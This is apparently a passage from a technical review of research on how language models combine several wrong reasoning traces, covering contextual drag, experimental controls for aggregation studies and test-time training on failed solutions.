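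In data from Wen and colleagues, Granite-4-H-Small, an open model from IBM, wrote 25 traces for each of the 30 problems of AIME 2025, and the grader marked all of them wrong. When the model read its own traces, 8.9% of its new solutions were correct. It solved three problems in more than half of its trials, and these three account for most of the correct solutions. Wen and colleagues do not discuss this result.

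It would be surprising if a model failed a problem 25 times and then solved it reliably by reading its failures, and grading errors may explain the result instead. The two stages use different prompts, and the first may have produced more correct answers in a form that the grader rejected. Another model in the study, Llama-3.3-70B, scored 20.8% on MATH-500 in the first stage but 73.8% on multiple-choice mathematics questions. Multiple choice is easier, but a difference this large makes grading errors plausible. Reading the Granite traces for those three problems would help show whether the grader rejected correct answers.

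### One recovery, step by step

Wen and colleagues also print a recovery in full. The problem, from AIME 2024, involves placing chips on a five-by-five grid from a supply of 25 white and 25 black ones. Each cell holds at most one chip, and all chips in the same row or column must have the same colour. The task is to count the arrangements to which no chip can be added without breaking these rules.

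No row or column can be empty in such an arrangement. If a row were empty, one could add a chip to it that matches the colour of any occupied column. Every row and column therefore has a colour, and there is a chip wherever a row and a column of the same colour meet. Five rows and five columns can be coloured in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways. Some of these are impossible, however: if every row is white, a black column would have no chips. The rows and columns must use the same colours, which leaves

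$$1 + 1 + (2^5 - 2)^2 = 902$$

arrangements: one all white, one all black, and 900 with both colours among the rows and among the columns.

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b gave four wrong solutions in the first round:

| Solution | Answer | What it gets right | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1,024 | No row or column is empty | Includes colourings in which a row or column has no match |
| 2 | 13,806 | Rows and columns must use the same colours | Also counts arrangements with empty rows or columns |
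| 4 | 122 | Rows and columns cannot both include empty ones | Assumes all the chips are one colour |

Each solution has the fact that the other lacks. Solution 2 even calculates 902 as the number of arrangements with no empty rows or columns, but then adds others that are not allowed.

In the second round, four separate runs of the model each read all four solutions. Two repeated 1,024 and two found 902. In its working, the first successful run starts from the problem and initially reaches 1,024. It then tests a case with white rows and black columns, finds that the board would be empty, and derives the rule that the colours must match. It reaches 902 before it mentions that solution 2 contains the same number. In the third round, all four runs read the second-round solutions and answered 902, and the procedure stopped because they agreed.

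The example shows that complementary errors can occur on a real competition problem, but not that the model combined the solutions. In the successful run, the model seems to have rederived the missing rule, and reading solution 2 may or may not have prompted it to do so. The model also solves 74.3% of AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt, so it could well have solved this problem from scratch.

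The process may also have begun with a correct answer among the wrong ones, contrary to what Wen and colleagues state. Solution 1 dismisses "other proposed counts", including 902, the correct answer. The runs that wrote the first-round solutions had evidently already read an earlier batch of traces, at least one of which seems to have proposed 902. The model would then have rejected the correct answer in one round and recovered it in the next.

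The earlier divisor-sum problem from Venkatraman and colleagues has a similar weakness. One of the four traces had already ruled out even divisors and reached the same list of candidates as the final solution. The model may have mostly followed that trace, adding a table and some wording from the others.

Wrong traces can also mislead a capable model. Wen and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on AIME 2025 was 87.2% when it read its own traces, but 80.1% when it read a mixture that included traces from three weaker models.

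### Agents that search and use tools

An agent's trace records its reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned, and can run to hundreds of steps. Eight such traces do not fit in one prompt. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) therefore store the traces outside the prompt and give the model that combines them tools for reading them. The model can fetch the final answers, search a trace for a phrase, or read up to five consecutive steps. They instruct the model to trust what a tool returned over the agent's conclusions from it. With eight traces, aggregation added 5.7% to the cost of producing them, compared with 41% for summarising every trace first.

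The aggregator cannot search the web. If it correctly answers a question about an obscure fact when none of the traces did, it must have used evidence in the traces or its own memory. Search tasks are therefore better than mathematics for detecting recombination, because the model is unlikely to find the answer from scratch without search tools.

The evidence so far is thin. Lee and colleagues describe cases in which the aggregator built a correct answer from traces that were all wrong, but they do not report how often this happened. A small model produced eight traces for each of 150 search questions, and 108 questions had at least one correct trace. The aggregator, a stronger model, read those traces and answered 109 questions correctly. At least one of its correct answers must therefore have come from a set of wrong traces, unless the language model that graded the answers made a mistake.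 There may have been more, since the aggregator could also have failed on some questions that had a correct trace.

Combining traces has a clearer benefit for long reports, which can be partly right. On a set of difficult medical questions, the small model's reports scored 8.7 on average, while a report it assembled from eight traces scored 28.0. Lee and colleagues also tested a version that had to pick one existing report, which did much worse on such tasks. But the best of the eight reports averaged 40.9, so the aggregator was still far from making full use of the traces.

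Most of the information useful to the aggregator was in the agents' tool results. When Lee and colleagues hid the agents' private reasoning from the aggregator, its average score over six benchmarks fell by 2.8 points for the weakest of three models and by 0.03 for the strongest. The aggregator also had more trouble using evidence than finding it. On a benchmark of expert-level questions, the strongest model failed 19 times despite having a correct trace available, and in 13 of those cases it had retrieved the right evidence but misread or ignored it.

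## Testing whether the wrong solutions helped

A model given only wrong traces may reach the correct answer without any help from them, so a researcher has to compare aggregation with the same model solving the problem from scratch. Most papers on aggregation leave this comparison out. For example, it is unclear whether the trained aggregator of Wang and colleagues, which solved 5.9% of all-wrong sets, would have done better or worse without the traces.

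### Solving the problem again without the traces

Farmanfarmaian ran the comparison with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on 60 problems from two 2025 competitions, the AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The model wrote 24 traces per problem. A program then assembled 472 sets of four traces with none, exactly one, or at least two correct. In 220 of these sets, all four traces were wrong. The model answered once with the problem and the four traces in its prompt and once with only the problem, under the same sampling settings and 16,384-token limit. In a third condition, the prompt included the four final answers but none of the reasoning.

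| Correct traces in the set | Aggregation | Fresh solve | Answers only | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 18.6% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 53.9% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 71.0% | 96.0% |

The model got 34 of the 220 sets right with four wrong traces in its prompt, and 61 right without them.

When a set had at least two correct traces, the result reversed, and aggregation beat a fresh solve by 29 points. Voting scored higher still and needed no further call to the model, though the gap between voting and aggregation could be chance. Fresh-solve scores also rise from row to row, even though the model never saw the traces in that condition, so part of the increase in aggregation from 15.5% to 67.2% comes from easier problems.

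The drop in accuracy on all-wrong sets came entirely from problems that the model could sometimes solve. On the 31 problems where at least one of the 24 traces was correct, the model answered 28 of 124 all-wrong sets correctly with the traces and 57 without. On the 24 problems that it had never solved, it answered 6 of 96 correctly with the traces and 4 without. Recombination would be most valuable on this second group, but the wrong traces barely helped there.

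### How firm the result is

Farmanfarmaian counts problems instead of sets because four sets from the same problem are not independent evidence. About 35 of the 55 problems had the same accuracy with and without the traces, so they give no evidence about the direction of the effect. For the other 20 or so, a sign test gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven. The reported p-value of 0.0118 matches a split of 16 problems to 4 in favour of the fresh solve over aggregation. With one correct trace, the p-value of 0.076 matches a split of 18 to 8 in favour of aggregation, and Farmanfarmaian treats this result as unresolved.

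The all-wrong result is only just statistically significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.0236 against a threshold of 0.025. It would have missed that threshold if one of the 20 problems had had the opposite outcome. Farmanfarmaian tested three kinds of set, and added the HMMT problems after the AIME alone gave an inconclusive p-value of 0.109. The plan for this extension predates the HMMT data, but the statistical correction for it came afterwards.

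Farmanfarmaian reran the test on the same sets, generating all the answers again and scoring each response twice, once by the first answer it contained and once by the last. Aggregation trailed the fresh solve by 11.8 points under one scoring rule and 15.9 under the other. This makes it unlikely that the original gap came from unlucky sampling, but the result may not hold for other problems.

The experiment is also limited to one small model without special training in aggregation. A reasoning-trained version of the model solved so many problems that only three yielded sets of solutions that were all wrong, too few to tell whether the loss persists. The traces stop at their first answer, which removes any correction the model made later.

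The model also wrote far less when it had traces to read, although both conditions had the same limit. On average, it read 18,722 tokens and wrote 1,737 with the traces, compared with 218 and 8,310 without them. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of being misled by the traces from the effect of writing less.

A plausible explanation is that the aggregator reasons less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that extra text in the prompt shortens a model's reasoning and suppresses behaviors such as checking results. When the researchers appended "Wait, let's check everything again." to reasoning produced with a long, distracting prompt, accuracy moved closer to its normal level. It recovered more when they also removed the distracting text. A similar intervention on an aggregator would show how much of the loss comes from stopping early.

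The loss also occurs in a model that writes longer solutions. In data from Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B in thinking mode scored 71.7% on AIME 2025 from the problem alone and 32.9% when it read eight wrong traces.

### Which part of the prompt matters

An aggregation prompt contains final answers, reasoning, a lot of extra text and an instruction to evaluate solutions. In further controls, Farmanfarmaian changes these one at a time, as far as possible.

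Showing only the final answers isolates the value of the reasoning. On all-wrong sets, adding the reasoning lowered accuracy by 3 points, a difference well within chance. On sets with two or more correct traces, it seemed to raise accuracy by 18 points. But in the rerun, that benefit fell from 16 points to under 1 when the program scored the last answer instead of the first. In 24 of the answers-only responses, the model had put the correct answer in a box, but the original rule had scored a number from earlier in the working.

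Wrong answers and wrong reasoning may also influence a model at different times. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model either a bare wrong answer or false evidence for one, and tracked how likely the model was to give that answer as it reasoned. When the model adopted the wrong answer without mentioning the hint, the probability typically reached 50% about a third of the way through with false evidence, but not until 72% of the way through with a bare answer. Some of the delay with a bare answer may be normal, since models often settle on an answer late.

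Replacing the traces with length-matched solutions to other problems tests whether their content matters. In the rerun, the model scored 29.1% with no traces, 17.3% with real wrong traces and 12.7% with irrelevant ones. Irrelevant text alone can therefore cause a loss this large. The model scored 4.5 points higher with real wrong traces than with irrelevant ones (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +11.8), so their content may have helped a little or not at all.

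In the off-topic condition, 104 of the model's 192 wrong answers matched an answer to one of the other problems. The model seems to have treated the task largely as a choice among the displayed answers, even though none of them related to the question.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports a similar result from a different experiment, in which a model continued traces that had been cut off just after a mathematical error. Giving the model a reference solution to the same problem raised its recovery rate by 22.5 to 26 points, but giving it solutions to other problems lowered the rate.

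On the constructed sum problems, the model scored 76.7% with the full traces, but 0% when it saw only the answers or only the problem. This shows that the prompt and model don't make recombination impossible, so that can't explain the poor result on competition problems. The sum problems rule out only that explanation, because adding two supplied numbers is about the easiest form of recombination.

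Finally, Farmanfarmaian moved each trace's final answer into a separate field, then either hid it or replaced it with a different wrong value. Replacement made the model 6.8 points more likely to give the new value (interval 2.3 to 11.8), so displayed answers influence the model somewhat. Hiding the answers changed accuracy by −0.5 points (−5.0 to +3.6). This does not show that the answers were harmless, because the remaining reasoning usually mentioned them too, and only two problems had no such earlier mention.

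Counting how often a wrong output matches one of the displayed answers is a more direct measure of copying, but it overstates copying because the model tends to repeat its own mistakes even when they aren't in the prompt. On the AIME sets, 84.5% of aggregation's wrong outputs matched a displayed answer, but so did 37.1% of the wrong outputs from fresh solves.

### Contextual drag

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider test of 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four mathematics competitions, two sets of multiple-choice questions, a code-reasoning test and an arithmetic puzzle called the Game of 24. The title refers to the tendency of failed attempts in the prompt to pull new solutions towards similar errors.

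For each task, they chose three strong open models and kept only the problems on which these had produced at least two correct and two wrong solutions. The wrong solutions then served as the traces for all 11 models, so a model might read its own work or another model's. The prompt told the model to check each trace step by step, judge it correct or incorrect, and then write a solution, reusing any sound ideas. These are some of the results:

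| Model | AIME 2025, no trace | One wrong | Two wrong | Game of 24, no trace | One wrong | Two wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% | – | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 51.0% | 79.5% | 56.7% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% | 77.3% | 56.9% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% | 78.5% | 43.4% | 25.5% |
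| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% | 78.3% | 41.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7% | 20.2% | 11.1% | 76.3% | 32.9% | 23.3% |

On the competition problems, most open models lost 10 to 20 points. Adding a second wrong trace sometimes lowered scores much further and sometimes had little effect. The AIME figures come from only 13 problems, with 16 attempts at each, but the Game of 24 figures cover 653 puzzles.

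The strongest models' scores fell much less. One wrong trace lowered GPT-5's score by an average of 2.9 points across the four competitions, and Gemini 3 Pro's by 1.7. Cheng and colleagues chose problems that were hard for open models, so these stronger models scored high, which left less room to see an effect. Even so, GPT-5's error rate on AIME 2025 rose from 12.5% to 18.3%. The Gemini figures may be unreliable, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro have identical scores in six of twelve conditions, which suggests a copying error.

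A few scores also improved. On HMMT 2024, Qwen3-8B rose from 21.9% to 27.0% with two wrong traces, and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 5.1% to 9.8%. The traces for that competition came from stronger models, so a weak model may have found useful steps in them. The evidence is weak, however, because there were only 16 problems.

The comparison adds a trace but also changes the instructions, which greatly affects some models' scores. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 50.7% on the four competitions without a trace and 17.5% with one wrong trace. It scored 40.1% when Cheng and colleagues kept the trace but removed the instruction to check it, so about two thirds of its apparent drag came from that instruction. Nemotron-32B scored 76% with no trace and about 62% with a wrong one, whether or not it was told to check it, so its loss has a different cause.

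### Measuring how far a solution follows the wrong trace

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to measure whether a model is following the trace, which lower accuracy does not show. In the game, the player combines four whole numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where the branches join. The tree edit distance between two attempts is the fewest changes needed to turn one tree into the other, where each change inserts, deletes or relabels one number or operation.

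With the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 7, a wrong attempt might be (7 + 3) × (4 − 2), which makes 20. The correct solution (7 − 3) × (4 + 2) is at distance 2 because it only swaps the plus and minus signs. Another correct solution, 4 × (7 − 3 + 2), has a differently shaped tree and is further away.

For each puzzle, the researchers measured the distance between the wrong trace and the models' solutions. Solutions written after reading the trace were closer to it, on average, than solutions written without it. They were still closer when the prompt no longer invited the models to reuse sound ideas, so the models were not just following that instruction.

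The distance measures influence, which is not always harmful. A model that repairs a nearly correct attempt will also produce a solution close to it, as in the example above. The case for drag depends on finding both that solutions became more like the wrong traces and that fewer solutions were correct.

### When the model knows that a trace is wrong

If models simply fail to notice the errors, telling them should help. Cheng and colleagues repeated the one-trace test with a prompt that says several times that the trace's final answer is incorrect and must not be copied. Separately, they went back to the original runs and kept only those in which the model itself had judged the trace incorrect. Here are the results on AIME 2025:

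| Model | No trace | One wrong trace | Same trace, labelled wrong | Runs in which the model rejected the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 71.4% | 80.6% |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.8% | 52.4% | 56.2% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 34.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 46.9% | 53.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 17.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7% | 20.2% | 30.8% | 44.3% |

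The label helped the Nemotron and Qwen models, but no model in the table matched the score it got when given no trace. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label than without it on all four competitions. New solutions to the Game of 24 also stayed closer to the wrong trace despite the label.

Multiple-choice questions were an exception. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU test, five of six models scored 4 to 13 points higher with a labelled wrong trace than with no trace. Cheng and colleagues point out that these questions depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, but a simpler explanation is that the label rules out one of the four options.

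The last column is weak evidence that some models benefit from a wrong trace once they have found the error. Nemotron-7B gained 15 points over its score with no trace, but the comparison selects the model's better runs, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. The models also write hidden working before they give a verdict, so a model may solve the problem, see that its answer differs from the trace's, and reject the trace for that reason. The verdict would then be a result of the correct solution, not its cause. GPT-OSS-20B remained below its score with no trace even after this favourable selection, so its loss is more convincing than Nemotron's gain.

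### Partial remedies

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up the trace before the model used it. In one, the model rewrites the trace to fix its mistakes. In the other, the model writes a plan from the problem alone, keeps only the steps of the trace that fit the plan, and solves the problem with those steps in its prompt.

Filtering by a plan generally worked better. On GPQA, Qwen3-32B scored 57.6% with no trace, 34.2% with a wrong trace and 58.4% with a filtered one. It scored 27.0% with a rewritten trace, perhaps because rewriting kept the original mistake and made it more polished. On HMMT 2025, filtering raised Nemotron-32B's score from 80.4% with no trace to 92.0%.

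That gain is not yet evidence that the filtered steps helped, because the filtering method calls the model three times, including once to plan a solution without seeing the trace. A fair comparison would have the model plan from the problem alone and then solve it, generating as much text in total as the filtering method does.

They also fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to start again when it found an error. Some training examples combined a verification that rejects a wrong trace with a separate solution that never mentions the trace. Others taught the model to reuse a correct trace. With one wrong trace, accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024 but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME 2025. Without a trace, the model had scored 51.9% on both. The training also made the model worse at using correct traces.

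### How recoveries and losses can both occur

Aggregation can raise average accuracy even if wrong traces lower it, so these losses are compatible with its successes. Venkatraman and colleagues got their large gains from repeated aggregation with the same Qwen3-4B model that Farmanfarmaian used, but their populations usually include correct solutions. Farmanfarmaian also found large gains when the sets included a correct solution. If aggregation gains about 24 points on sets with a correct trace and loses about 12 on sets without one, it raises average accuracy as long as fewer than two thirds of the sets are all wrong. This is a rough calculation from deliberately assembled sets.

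Recoveries from all-wrong sets do not contradict the losses either, because a recovery rate leaves out the problems that the model would have solved without the traces. Some recoveries also start from missing answers rather than wrong ones. *ReSolve* (2026), which describes a method for re-examining problems on which traces disagree, reports three correct answers in one setting that none of the four traces had given, but in all three cases no trace had given any answer. The extra attempt may have finished work that the earlier ones left incomplete.

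Repeated revision of a single trace also gives mixed results. In *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), small models wrote eight traces, revised each one over four rounds and voted on the results. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% on MATH-500 this way, compared with 29.4% when voting on eight unrevised traces. But each round of revision takes three calls per trace, so the method makes 104 calls instead of eight. The gain barely depends on finding errors, since the model still scored 55.6% without the step in which it criticises its own work. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it repeatedly revised its solutions, while voting on independent attempts improved.

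*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) offers one theoretical reason why reading failures might help in some cases and not in others. Reflecting on a failed attempt saves work when it locates an error near the start of the solution, because this rules out everything that could follow from the faulty step. Locating an error near the end rules out very little. Under the paper's mathematical assumptions, a model that locates only late errors is no more likely to choose a correct first step even after exponentially many failures. Unreliable praise is also risky, because it leads the model to build on wrong steps. An aggregator told to keep whatever looks sound runs this risk with every trace it reads.

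### Failures that come with new information

A failed attempt at repairing software can include test results, which a mathematics trace lacks. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 181 failed attempts by gpt-5.4-mini to fix real Python bugs. Retrying with no record of the failure succeeded in 29.8% of cases. Retrying with some record of it raised the success rate by 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points, but none of these gains was statistically significant.

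They also added a control that mathematics studies could borrow, in which the agent learns only that an earlier attempt failed. In a follow-up with 156 of the failures, showing the full transcript raised the repair rate by 12.2 points over the notice alone, so the transcript's content seems to have helped. This was the only significant result among twelve planned comparisons, and the larger gpt-5.4 did not clearly show the same benefit. The apparent gains shrank when the repairs were checked against the full test suites, because agents that had seen the earlier test results more often broke something else.

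Tests on newer models suggest that their earlier reasoning still makes them more likely to keep a wrong answer. In *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of picture puzzles, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max continued from a wrong answer with or without their earlier reasoning. Removing the reasoning made the models 32 and 39 points less likely to keep the wrong answer. But correct answers rose only slightly, so the models mostly switched to other wrong answers. Removing the reasoning also caused some errors where the models had been right.

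Summaries of failed attempts may preserve the mistake. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), a test of agents that solve puzzles on a screen, an agent wrote 24 accounts of its own failures. In all 24, it blamed execution or observation, such as a missing screenshot. It recommended continuing with the failed plan in 15 of them and never proposed a different plan.

These results don't show how the strongest current models handle sets in which every solution is wrong. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, and the experiments on newer models use pictures, software or screens, where a failure can provide new evidence. Repeating Farmanfarmaian's full set of controls on a newer model would take few resources, as long as the problems are hard enough for the model to fail several times.

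### A checklist of controls

| Control | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Fresh solve by the same model on the same problems | A correct answer from an all-wrong set proves recombination |
| Equal amounts of writing, or equal total computation | The traces caused a difference that came from working more or less |
| Final answers without the reasoning | The reasoning helped, when the answers alone would have done as much |
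| Off-topic traces of the same length | Errors in the traces caused a loss that any long prompt would cause |
| The same instructions with and without a trace | The trace caused a loss that came from an instruction to check it |
| A notice that an earlier attempt failed, without the attempt | The content of the failure helped, when the warning was enough |
| Constructed problems that require parts of two wrong traces | Recombination is impossible, when the test could not have detected it |
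| Scoring by both the first and the last answer | The model failed or copied, when the program read the wrong number |

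## Training on wrong solutions before answering

Wrong traces in the prompt lower most models' accuracy, at least partly because the extra text stays in the context while the model works. In test-time training, the model instead trains briefly on the traces, then answers without them in the prompt.

The technique is easiest to understand with correct examples. ARC is a collection of visual puzzles, each with a few solved examples of a hidden rule. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* reports that training on such examples just before answering gave up to six times the accuracy of fine-tuned baselines. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 53.0% this way. *Specialization After Generalization* suggests that this works because even large models have too few weights to do every task as well as they could, and a little extra training lets them specialise in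 the task at hand.

Training on wrong traces before answering should backfire, because it makes the model more likely to repeat their final answers. Wu and colleagues try to avoid this with a method called TTT-Consolidate. They first train the model on thousands of other problems so that, at test time, a few steps of training on wrong traces will move it towards a correct solution.

### Two nested loops

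At test time, TTT-Consolidate handles each problem as follows:

1. A program attaches a LoRA adapter to a model whose own weights stay frozen.
2. The model trains on all eight traces together for a few steps, which change only the adapter.
3. The model receives the problem without the traces. The prompt refers to them as "the information you memorized" and asks for a step-by-step solution.

Step 2 is the inner loop. For a problem $x$ with traces $y_1, \dots, y_K$, its loss is

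$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inner}}(\phi) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{t=1}^{N_k} \log p_{\theta,\phi}(y_{k,t} \mid x, y_{k,1}, \dots, y_{k,t-1}).$$

Here $K$ is the number of traces, $N_k$ is the number of tokens in trace $k$, and $y_{k,t}$ is the $t$-th of those tokens. The frozen weights are $\theta$, the adapter's weights are $\phi$, and $p_{\theta,\phi}$ is the probability that the model gives a token with the adapter attached. This is the ordinary next-token loss, added up over the traces. Each step changes the adapter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

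$$\phi^{(s)} = \phi^{(s-1)} - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{inner}}(\phi^{(s-1)}), \qquad s = 1, \dots, S,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the adapter's weights, and $S$ is the number of steps.

The outer loop prepares the starting adapter $\phi^{(0)}$. For each training problem there is a correct solution $z$ of $M$ tokens, written by GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think. The loss on that solution, for any adapter $\phi$, is

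$$\ell(\phi) = -\sum_{t=1}^{M} \log p_{\theta,\phi}(z_t \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}),$$

where $z_t$ is the $t$-th token of the solution. The outer loss is this quantity after the inner loop has finished:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{outer}}(\phi^{(0)}) = \ell(\phi^{(S)}).$$

Training then adjusts $\phi^{(0)}$ so that the adapter which comes out of the inner loop makes the correct solution likely. A short calculation shows what this encourages. For a single small step,

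$$\ell(\phi^{(1)}) \approx \ell(\phi^{(0)}) - \alpha \, \nabla \ell(\phi^{(0)}) \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{inner}}(\phi^{(0)}).$$

The outer loop can reduce the left side by making the starting adapter better at solving problems, an improvement that doesn't depend on the traces. It can also make the two gradients point in similar directions, so that a step that makes the wrong traces more likely also makes the correct solution more likely.

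The earlier counting problem shows how the gradients could agree. Across its three wrong traces, the correct counts 9, 81 and 648 each appear twice, while each mistaken count appears only once. Training on all three traces therefore pushes the model harder towards the correct counts than towards the mistakes, much like a majority vote on each step instead of on the final answer. If most of the traces shared a mistake, the same training would reinforce it.

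The two-loop design comes from work on true statements and documents. *PERK* (Chen, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) used it to store a long text in an adapter, so that a model could answer questions about the text without having it in the prompt. TTT-Consolidate seems to reuse *PERK*'s inner-loop settings: four steps, a learned step size for every layer and step, and a small network that sets how much each token counts in the loss. In *RECKONING* (2023), a forerunner of both methods, using a single fixed step size instead of learned ones reduced accuracy by 34.2% on average. If TTT-Consolidate also learns token weights, the outer loop could train the weighting network to give final answers very little weight, which would be worth checking.

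Differentiating through every inner step takes a lot of memory, so both methods track only the last few. Chen and colleagues found that leaving out three of the four steps reduced accuracy on an easy retrieval task only from 100% to 98.8%. The adapter is also fairly large. At rank 256, it adds about 2.1 million weights to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, or 12.5% of the matrix's own number of weights.

Training before answering does not require incorrect reasoning traces. In *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis* (2026), the model writes its own practice examples for a task and trains on them before answering.

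### The training problems and the test sets

For the outer loop, Wu and colleagues assembled 12,810 mathematics problems with 63,507 groups of traces from four models. They favoured groups in which most traces were wrong, so that the model could not do well by repeating the most common answer.

The test set has 1,645 questions from ten benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks cover mathematics, from the AIME to research-level questions, and two cover science more broadly. Five models each attempted every question eight times, giving 40 traces per question. For the all-wrong test, the researchers picked eight wrong traces from these 40. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced 51% of the selected traces, while two of the stronger models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced 9% and 5%. The traces are short, with a median of 762 tokens, because they leave out the models' hidden reasoning.

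These sets are an extreme case of selection, because every one of the 1,645 questions has a set of eight wrong traces, including the many questions that the answering model can usually solve. Half of the wrong traces come from a much weaker model. A set of eight wrong traces is therefore weak evidence of how hard a question is for the answering model. On TheoremQA, which makes up almost half of the test set, Qwen3-4B answers 68.6% of the questions correctly in thinking mode with no traces.

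When all 40 attempts at a question were correct, Wu and colleagues created wrong traces by having frontier models rewrite some of the attempts to contain errors. This affected the all-wrong sets for only two questions, too few to matter.

### Results on all-wrong sets

Wu and colleagues tested two answering models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. They report the plain average of the ten benchmark scores. The table adds an average, calculated from the same scores, in which every question counts equally.

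| Method | 1.7B, ten benchmarks | 1.7B, all questions | 4B, ten benchmarks | 4B, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Traces in the prompt, thinking mode | 13.0% | 17.4% | 19.6% | 21.8% |
| TTT-Consolidate | 23.6% | 26.1% | 40.8% | 36.6% |
| Problem alone, thinking mode | 28.5% | 41.6% | 46.7% | 55.0% |

TTT-Consolidate clearly beats the best method that puts the traces in the prompt, whichever average one uses. Mislabelled traces probably don't explain the gap. If some of the "wrong" traces were actually correct, a model that read them in its prompt could have copied their answers and gained at least as much.

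But the model does better still without the traces if it thinks for longer. Wu and colleagues report that thinking mode leads by 4.9 points for the smaller model and 4.5 for the larger, although the larger model's benchmark scores imply 5.9. When every question counts equally, the lead grows to about 15 and 18 points.

The two averages differ so much because the benchmarks vary greatly in size. TheoremQA has 800 questions and Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, has 12. The larger model got four of the 12 right with TTT-Consolidate and none in thinking mode. Those four answers add 3.3 points to its ten-benchmark average. Without Apex, thinking mode leads by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 10.2 for the larger one.

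The most interesting exception is ArXivMath, a set of 72 research-level questions. The larger model scored 37.9% with TTT-Consolidate and 16.7% in thinking mode, a difference of about 15 questions. The wrong traces may have contained ideas that the model doesn't find by itself. Thinking mode may also have run out of tokens, since the researchers capped it at 16,384 and the hardest questions tend to need the longest reasoning. Rerunning thinking mode on these 72 questions with a higher cap would test this and take little compute.

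With "minority" sets, which contain at most three correct traces and may contain none, TTT-Consolidate overtakes thinking mode on the ten-benchmark average, scoring 35.4% with the smaller model and 57.6% with the larger. The improvement over all-wrong sets varies by benchmark. For the larger model, correct traces made almost no difference on AIME 2025, where it scored 69.5% with all-wrong sets and 69.6% with minority sets, but they raised its GPQA score from 22.5% to 64.6%.

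### What it costs

Once the traces exist, TTT-Consolidate is fast. With the smaller model, the inner loop took 1.9 seconds on one high-end graphics processor and writing the answer took 23.3 seconds. Reading the traces in thinking mode took 55 seconds in total. TTT-Consolidate uses about 6 gigabytes of extra memory at its peak.

Most of the computation in TTT-Consolidate goes into producing the traces. By Wu and colleagues' count, generating one trace takes about a twelfth of the computation for the whole procedure. Most of the traces came with long hidden working, so a thinking-mode attempt from scratch probably takes about as much computation as one trace. On that rough estimate, the model could make about a dozen independent attempts with the computation that TTT-Consolidate uses for one answer.

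The paper compares its method with extra voting. On minority sets, the method scored 35.4% with the smaller model, while voting over 18 traces scored 22.6% with 1.5 times the computation. However, a single thinking-mode attempt by the same model averages 28.5% on these benchmarks, so the votes probably came from a worse pool of traces than the model would produce by itself. The paper doesn't include the fair test, which is voting over a dozen of the model's own thinking-mode attempts.

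### Does the gain come from the traces?

Wu and colleagues ran several controls on all-wrong sets in which they changed only what the model trains on before it answers:

| Material for the inner loop | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (no update) | 7.5% |
| Eight copies of the question | 5.4% |
| Traces from other problems | 4.0% |
| One trace per adapter, with a vote on the eight answers | 11.7% |
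| All eight traces together | 22.0% |

On four mathematics benchmarks with 147 questions in total, the averages match those of a version of the smaller model with extra reinforcement learning. The model solved about 11 of the questions without the update and about 35 with it.

The most informative comparison is with training on other problems' traces. Both conditions involve the same kind of training on the same kind of text, but accuracy is 18 points higher with the relevant traces, so the content of the traces seems to matter in TTT-Consolidate. When Farmanfarmaian put wrong traces in the prompt, accuracy was only 4.5 points higher than with irrelevant ones, a difference that could have been chance.

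Part of the 18-point gap may still come from harm done by the irrelevant traces. The model is prompted to reason from what it has memorised, so after memorising solutions to other problems it might answer one of those instead. The score of 4.0%, below the 7.5% for no update, fits this explanation. But if the no-update score is a fair baseline, this harm accounts for only 3.5 of the 18 points.

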